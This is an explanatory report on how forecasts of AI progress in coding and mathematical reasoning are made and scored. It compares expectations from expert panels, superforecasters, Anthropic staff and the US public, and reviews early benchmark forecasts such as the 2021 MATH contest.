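# Forecasts of AI progress in coding and reasoning: expert and public expectations, and why the pace is often underestimated

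## How forecasts of AI progress are made and judged

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or how well they will score on some test. Since 2021, researchers have collected many forecasts about writing computer code and solving hard problems in mathematics and reasoning, two skills that are unusually easy to check. Enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened, and a common conclusion is that people underestimate the pace of progress. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one scores the forecasts and how many separate surprises the record contains.

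In December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics they have moved on from exam questions to open problems. By May 2026 an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the result to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". The same mathematician thought that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard, and that progress in AI mathematics did not seem about to level off.

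### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems and compare them over time. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark for code. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), its tasks come from large open-source projects such as the plotting library matplotlib, and its makers kept only those that are well specified and that a program can check. In mathematics, researchers often use the AIME, an American school contest with 15 questions and a 180-minute limit. Every answer is a whole number, which makes marking easy. Research mathematics is harder to mark. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes a benchmark for which mathematicians submit statements from their unpublished work, AI systems get one attempt at each, and human referees grade the proofs much as referees for a journal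 would.

A benchmark loses its use once the best systems all score near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when statistical noise swamps the differences between the leading systems and their scores are also close to the observed ceiling. If the leaders bunch together at a low score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better method may spread them out again. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

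R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0, when the systems' scores are clearly different, to 1, when they are indistinguishable. The method reduces the influence of large test sets by using the square root of the number of questions, which is 20 for a benchmark of 400. If the leader scores 95% on that benchmark and the fifth system 92%, SE is about 0.078, R is about 0.39 and S is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

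Saturation can mean AI has mastered the task, or just that the test is too small or too coarse to distinguish strong systems. Either way, it makes forecasts harder to judge, because someone who predicts a score of 80% can be at most 20 points too low, however fast progress is. Developers also drop old tests from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or on MATH-500, a set of contest problems. A forecasting question that relies on published scores may never get a clear answer.

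### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon measure partly because benchmarks saturate so quickly. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks and timed people on most of them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

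They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6 for base-2 logarithms. A system with a two-hour horizon then has about a 35% chance of success at a four-hour task, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. That fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons.

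Success varies more from task to task than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

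The same unit can be used in mathematics, but with more guesswork. To place AIME questions on the scale, METR spread the exam's 180 minutes over its 15 questions, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and adjusted for how often a strong contestant would solve each one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same unit to a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and estimated that the horizon of leading models doubles about every 75 days. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

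Equal proportional increases on this scale can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend a straight line of doublings assume that each doubling is equally difficult. The measure also has a saturation problem. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged task suite held relatively few tasks that the newest models fail, and since May it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

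### Whose expectations

Staff of AI companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Their expectations often reach the public through executives' remarks. At the start of 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Such a forecast is hard to score because it says something might happen without giving a probability.

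Domain experts are people recruited for a survey because of their professional knowledge, such as computer scientists and economists. Expert panels usually include people from the industry, so this group overlaps with company staff. Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record. The psychologist Phil Tetlock and collaborators gave that name to the most accurate two percent of forecasters in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and a company, Good Judgment Inc, has since certified others. Most of their record concerns geopolitics, so it is unclear whether their skill carries over to AI. Surveys of the public show what people without special knowledge or a forecasting record expect.

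The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, found that the vast majority of its forecasts predict far less progress than the leaders of AI companies do when they say superintelligence is imminent.

### Forms of forecast and their scores

The simplest kind of forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, then 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2% mostly reflects the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For this question the Clay Institute has to recognise the solution,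 and it waits at least two years after publication. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland could put the chance close to zero however capable AI became.

A forecaster can also name a median year, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Each of these figures is a median of medians, because each person gave a median year and the survey reports the middle answer in each group. The figures don't show how much people disagreed or how uncertain each person was. In LEAP, disagreement between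 experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

A forecast of a quantity such as a benchmark score gives a median and a range, for example a median of 70% and a 90% chance that the score will be between 55% and 85%. A common way to score these forecasts is the log score, which rewards forecasters for placing a lot of probability close to the actual value.

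For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, fᵢ the probability given on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event 5% and another gives it 25%:

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
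|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 25% | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 | (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, both think it unlikely, but when it happens the first receives a 60% larger penalty under the Brier score, which measures squared error. If they give the same forecasts on 20 such questions and only one event occurs, the 5% forecaster does better, with an average penalty of 0.0475 compared with 0.0875. The 25% forecaster does better only when more than 15% of the events occur. Over many questions, forecasters need to be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty.

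### When a miss counts as underestimation

A single surprising result is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate progress. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect half of all results to exceed the median forecast and one in ten to exceed the 90th percentile. In this report, underestimation means a systematic bias in which, across many questions, progress is faster than forecast more often than the stated probabilities imply.

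*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) shows how to test forecasts for bias. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, and its tournament had 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, Prieto checked where the true value fell in the forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the range. They were spread nearly evenly when all the questions were taken together, but this overall result hid two opposite biases. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

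Several misses in the same direction may be weaker evidence against a forecaster than they seem. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of four outcomes, and all four happened. The chance of that would be 1 in 10,000 if the outcomes were independent, but 1 in 10 if one common cause settled them all. AI questions asked in the same years tend to share causes, because a single new training method can raise scores on every mathematics test at once. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four AI questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on which progress was faster than participants expected.

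Metaculus proposes giving related questions less weight, because a hundred copies of one question should count as one. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). In a group of four, each question's weight is 0.46 and the total is 1.86, so four related misses would count for less than two separate ones. The formula is a rule of thumb, and reasonable people will disagree about how closely two benchmarks are related, but treating related benchmarks as independent is clearly wrong. Metaculus found considerable noise in its rankings of forecasters even with more than 100 questions.

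Timing can also mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens. In 2026, faster-than-expected progress has already resolved some of these questions, while forecasts that were too optimistic have yet to be proved wrong.

### Capability and impact

Forecasts of capability are about what a system can do when tested, while forecasts of use, revenue or economic effect are about what people and firms do with it. The same person can underestimate capability and overestimate the rest. Prieto's results are some evidence of this pattern, since benchmarks came in ahead of expectations and other indicators came in behind. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

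Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that its capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. His median forecast was that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with 7.3% for the median expert. His forecast was lower because he expected city-by-city regulation and manufacturing to slow the rollout, however capable the technology became.

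In software, METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's full day of work. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it. In an earlier experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack.

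The effect of AI on real work is even harder to measure. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that how much people think AI speeds them up can differ from the measured effect.

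## What the public, experts and AI company staff expect

AI company staff generally expect the fastest progress and the public the slowest, with most outside experts in between. The groups differ little over what AI can do now or will be able to do within a few months, but they differ greatly over 2030 and later. The main evidence comes from LEAP and from a survey that the AI company Anthropic ran in August 2026 among its own staff and a large sample of American adults.

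### Who answers LEAP's questions

LEAP's expert panel has 339 members: 119 work on AI policy at places such as Brookings and RAND, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they did not sample any profession at random. Most of the economists and over half of the computer scientists are professors. Only 20 of the industry members, about 6% of the whole panel, work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which LEAP counts as the leading AI companies.

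LEAP also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey; 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked about AI in science. The experts seem to take the task fairly seriously. Over the first three waves, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and the reasons they wrote for their forecasts averaged 92 words.

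LEAP's organisers recruited the public sample largely from people who had taken part in earlier research and had been especially engaged. They then reweighted the answers to match the US population, which means counting some answers more than others. For example, if people over 65 were 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers would count double. Reweighting corrects for characteristics that the organisers know about and can compare with a census, but it doesn't correct for participants being unusually keen to take surveys. These participants may well follow AI news more closely than the average American does, in which case the gap between experts and the average American is wider than LEAP's figures indicate.

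Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other, which is evidence against carelessness as the main explanation for the public's answers.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, collected the answers to Wave 8 between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its published summary gives no AGI figures for the public.

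| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year AI reaches 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

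The seven-year gap between experts and the public on software is odd, because their near-term forecasts agreed. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, about double its level when the survey began. Reaching eight hours from there takes less than one and a half more doublings. The public's two median forecasts are consistent only if each of those doublings takes about seven years. The figure is about three years for experts and about 15 months for superforecasters. People probably answered the two questions separately, so they may not believe progress will slow that suddenly. Still, the mismatch suggests that much of the public's pessimism about 2030 doesn't come from a low opinion of current progress.

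Wave 8 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The event counts only if more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

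The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates their confidence. There is also some doubt about the definition, because a footnote in the Institute's summary describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of quality with no limit on cost.

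The first three waves, in 2025, covered the use of AI as well as its abilities. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and would assist with 18% of US working hours. The public's medians were 50% and 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts in these waves and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest.

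These figures compare the groups' median answers, but their forecasts overlap heavily. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to have a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public. If that is a relative increase over a 50% chance, the expert would have the faster forecast about 58% of the time. Experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

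Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed in 2025, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. In Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier median dates than experts for both eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts overall, but it makes it hard to assume that they are the more sceptical group.

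### Experts and company leaders

The leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates than most LEAP experts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In the same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AGI during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis was more cautious in August 2025, saying AGI was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five. The leaders use different definitions, so their dates are only loosely comparable with a panel's forecasts.

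For this comparison, LEAP described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for the moderate scenario in between. LEAP asked which scenario the average panelist would pick in 2030, so these percentages are forecasts of opinion.

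*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the wording of the scenarios because even the slow one assumes contested progress. For example, the slow scenario includes a detail about household robots, and a Metaculus question compatible with that detail had a forecast of mid-2032, after the scenario's date. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes would have no option that fitted, which makes the 28% hard to interpret. This matters less for the 23%, unless the generous description of slow progress led panelists to expect more progress overall.

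The two sides disagreed even more about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued, which would be a noticeable slowdown but far from mass unemployment. Staff at Amodei's company also disagree about this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market so far. The headline goes further than the evidence, since Amodei's five-year window runs until 2030.

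### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

Executives' expectations may be unusual even within their own companies. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees from every department and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions.

The two samples differ in ways that affect the comparison. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned the adults through an online panel that people choose to join, then weighted their answers by age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. The staff answered an internal poll, which Sacher and colleagues did not weight. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, whereas all the staff answered about 2030. The adults could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a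 Korean summary of the survey. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could do by 2030 (workers only) | 75% | 28% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 (workers only) | over half | 5% |
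| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 59% | 26% |

The Nobel figure comes from a list of eight tasks that began with everyday emails. For each task, people chose when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any firm actually used it that way. Everyone was therefore judging capability, though each person had to decide what "Nobel-level" meant. The figure leaves out "don't know" answers, which makes the public look somewhat more optimistic than it is. If between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know" to this question, then between 31% and 34% of all adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

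Staff and public largely agreed on which of the tasks AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of the link was very similar. Their unemployment forecasts differed because the two groups started from different views of AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, most staff expected US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower.

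The public's answers changed little when Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. The largest change was on Nobel-level discovery, where the share rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would not normally produce a five-point change in samples of this size. People may have changed their minds within a few weeks, or the panel may have included a slightly different mix of people, but two surveys are not enough to tell which.

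Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and raises money from investors who expect rapid progress. Sacher and colleagues stress that the staff's answers are not a company forecast. LEAP, which Anthropic does not run, also found that the public expects less progress than better-informed groups do, so the gap seems real. Anthropic's interest matters more for how the company interprets the gap. McCrory, one of the survey's authors, argues that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside the company may later happen elsewhere. If that holds for expectations too, American workers should be giving answers like the staff's by early 2028. But using a tool early doesn't make someone good at predicting how it will improve. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, is right that nobody can yet tell which group has the better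 forecast, since questions about 2030 cannot be fully scored for another four years.

### Does access to better AI explain the gap?

The obvious explanation is that insiders see better AI. Anthropic staff have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and can often try unreleased models. They also use AI far more intensively. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out work in many steps by themselves) were doing six hours of interactive work at the company for every hour worked by an employee. Zhou notes that non-technical staff each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as the average for 2021 to 2025. These are the company's own figures,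 and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. Still, people whose jobs have changed this much in a year may well expect as much change again over the next four years.

However, early access to models cannot explain the gap between experts and the public in LEAP. Very few of its experts work for the leading AI companies, and its superforecasters were chosen for their forecasting record, yet both groups gave far earlier dates than the public for eight-hour software tasks. Seeing a model a few months before its release should also move a forecast by only a few months, but the median expert and the median member of the public were seven years apart.

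Access to stronger models doesn't fully explain the gap in Anthropic's survey either. If staff had stronger models in mind, the disagreement should show up first in answers about what AI can do today, but the two groups largely agree on that. The question may have been too coarse to detect a difference, because two people can agree that AI writes a report as well as a professional while one of them gets far more out of it. The answers on time saved suggest that it was, since 59% of staff but only 26% of American AI users said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. However, the two groups also have different jobs and different skill in using AI, so better models are only one possible reason for the difference.

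A popular version of the argument is that the public judges AI by free or outdated products. This is plausible but unproven. The public's agreement with staff about present abilities is some evidence against it, since people who knew only weak versions should rate today's AI lower than staff do. A good test would record which version each person uses and compare people who do similar work.

### Different jobs and uneven performance

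Part of the gap reflects the different jobs people do. When Sacher and colleagues asked how much of people's own work AI could do, staff were thinking of computer work at a technology company, while the public included electricians, nurses and drivers. IT之家 reports that workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest figures, and that people in technology, business and finance gave higher ones. If half of American workers had jobs that AI could barely touch and answered 5%, the other half would only need to answer 51% for the overall average to be 28%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the 47-point difference in the averages does not directly measure disagreement about the technology. The question about Nobel-level discovery did not depend on respondents' own jobs, and the gap there was still 52 points.

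AI's abilities are also uneven, so people who use it for different things get different impressions. The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) is a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out for Anthropic in November and December 2025. In it, 75% rated AI at least as good as people at research, but only 44% rated it that highly at service and support. Someone who mostly uses AI through customer-service chatbots could reasonably think less of it than a programmer does. The survey did not test whether such impressions affect forecasts for 2030.

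People who use a leading model give higher figures for their own work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users of its Claude models. About a third thought AI could already handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% put the share between 60% and 90%, and around 4% thought Claude could do their whole job. Even if everyone else had answered zero, the average would be at least 22%, not far below what American workers on average expect for 2030. But Claude users probably include a much higher share of office workers and programmers than the general population, and people who find AI useless tend to stop using it.

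### Slow effects on the economy

Another proposed cause is that AI's effects are hard to see from outside. In *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), McCrory describes a J-curve in which productivity can stall or dip before it rises, because firms must first spend money on reorganising their data and work. By McCrory's estimate, the range of tasks models can do on their own doubles every four to seven months, yet US unemployment has stayed near 4%. Someone who judges AI by its effect on jobs or prices would see little reason to expect dramatic change by 2030.

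This may be part of the explanation, but experts and superforecasters live in the same economy and read the same statistics, yet expect faster progress in software than the public does. They may be better at distinguishing what AI can do from what firms have done with it so far, though this is also conjecture.

### Who joins an AI company

People who expect AI to change the world within a few years have more reason to apply to Anthropic than people who think the idea is hype. Employees who stop believing this have more reason to leave, and those who stay talk to each other every day. So the fact that 91% expect Nobel-level discoveries may reflect recruitment as much as what people learn on the job.

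LEAP's industry experts made much the same forecasts as its economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that people who work in the AI industry don't generally make extreme forecasts. However, most of LEAP's industry experts work outside the leading companies, and the forecasts of the few who work inside them could be different without changing the group's median much.

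Researchers could separate the effect of the job from the effect of who applies by asking recruits about their expectations when they join and again a year later. Wilmers and colleagues used a similar design to study output. They followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

Evidence about ordinary users has the same weakness. In the Anthropic Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of people who never used it. This gap may reflect who uses AI rather than the effect of using it. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users, who used AI daily both at work and at home, described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. They also tended to be young, male and urban. However, people with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more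 with what AI does, were nearly ten percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high-school education or less.

Even if using AI did make people less worried, it would be unclear how it had changed their forecasts. Anthropic suggests that users may have learned to work alongside AI or discovered its limits. People who learned to work alongside it could still expect rapid progress, while those who discovered its limits would probably expect less. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving a random half of the participants access to a leading model for several months and asking all of them for dated forecasts before and after.

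### Worry about AI is not a forecast

Polls often ask whether AI is developing too fast. A "yes" means that someone would like AI to develop more slowly than they think it is. This is an attitude rather than a forecast, so later events can't show it to be accurate or inaccurate. Even someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2060 can think that is too soon. Similarly, 27% of Americans in the Anthropic Public Record put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make sure that AI serves humanity. They could hold any view about when AI will reach a given level.

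LEAP's Wave 8 suggests that people's attitudes toward AI do not always match their forecasts of its progress. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for eight-hour software tasks and were also the most likely to expect AI to have a good effect on the country. The public gave the latest date and was the least hopeful. On one question, experts and the public gave nearly the same answer, with about two-thirds of each expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, even though their dates for eight-hour software tasks were seven years apart.

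Surveys by the Pew Research Center also show a wide gap in attitudes between US adults and AI experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed them in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The public is willing to use AI for daily chores but fears that it will wear away human abilities and that nobody can really control it. In his summary, Wiblin calls the contrast with AI insiders' optimism "night and day". A fear that AI will escape control fits at least as well with expecting it to become very powerful as with underestimating it, so this gap is not evidence that the public underestimates AI.

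### Where the public expects more

The public sometimes expects more progress than the experts do, as it did in about a fifth of the comparisons in LEAP's first three waves. Economic growth may be a more striking case. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into an economic model to see how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if those answers were right. The median growth rate was 17.1% for Anthropic staff and 5.4% for American adults. 赵 gives the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth projection as 1.7% and the Federal Reserve's most optimistic one as about 2.4%, so the public's answers imply growth more than twice as fast as the higher official figure. But few of these adults would have named 5.4% themselves, since the number depends on the model as well as on their answers.

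The public can also look sceptical or bold depending on the question. In LEAP's 2025 survey, only 6% of the public expected AI to reach about 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. A year later, 39% of adults in Anthropic's survey expected Nobel-level discoveries by 2030, although that sounds harder to achieve. The surveys used different samples, and AI improved considerably between them. Most people can also imagine a great scientific discovery, but very few know what scoring 90% on a specialist mathematics test would involve.

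## Forecasts and results in mathematics and reasoning

The largest misses in AI forecasting are in mathematics. In August 2021, forecasters expected that AI would not solve half of a set of school contest problems until 2025, but it did so in less than a year. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, the Metaculus forecast for one was about 2035. Some forecasts made between these two were good, and the misses are less independent of one another than a list of them suggests.

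### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the first of these forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. His group had recently released MATH, a set of contest problems with free-form answers, and the best model solved 6.9% of them. The group had found that larger models did only slightly better, and thought substantial progress would need new algorithms. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for existing models.

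Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Their median forecasts for MATH were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. The range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, although Hypermind's software limited how wide a range anyone could enter. Steinhardt found these numbers surprisingly high and was not sure that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

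| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress was slightly faster than forecast in video recognition and slightly slower in resistance to altered images, but both results were within the ranges.

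The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a one-day delay would have made the 2022 forecast too high instead of far too low. The 2023 forecast would still have been too low, since the best score that year was 69.6% and the median forecast was 21%. By 2025 leading models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems. The later results are better evidence of a real forecasting error than the famous 2022 result, because they don't depend on the timing of a single paper.

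Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, the software narrowed their ranges, and most of them were used to forecasting geopolitics. None of this seems to explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile with better software. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026, with no limits on its shape. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

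One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that a better starting point was how scores on other benchmarks had moved soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH in 2021, so a low score was weak evidence of how hard it would be to raise. The reader admitted that this was hindsight, but still thought that a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance.

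### What changed in the second year

In July 2022, two weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly too much progress, and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH this time, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running.

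Steinhardt had listed ways MATH scores might rise, such as larger models and better prompting, and could easily imagine a combined gain of 14 percentage points. The actual gain was somewhat larger. He had expected only some of the improvements to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises scores further. These errors were modest, and his ranges were wide enough to include the actual result.

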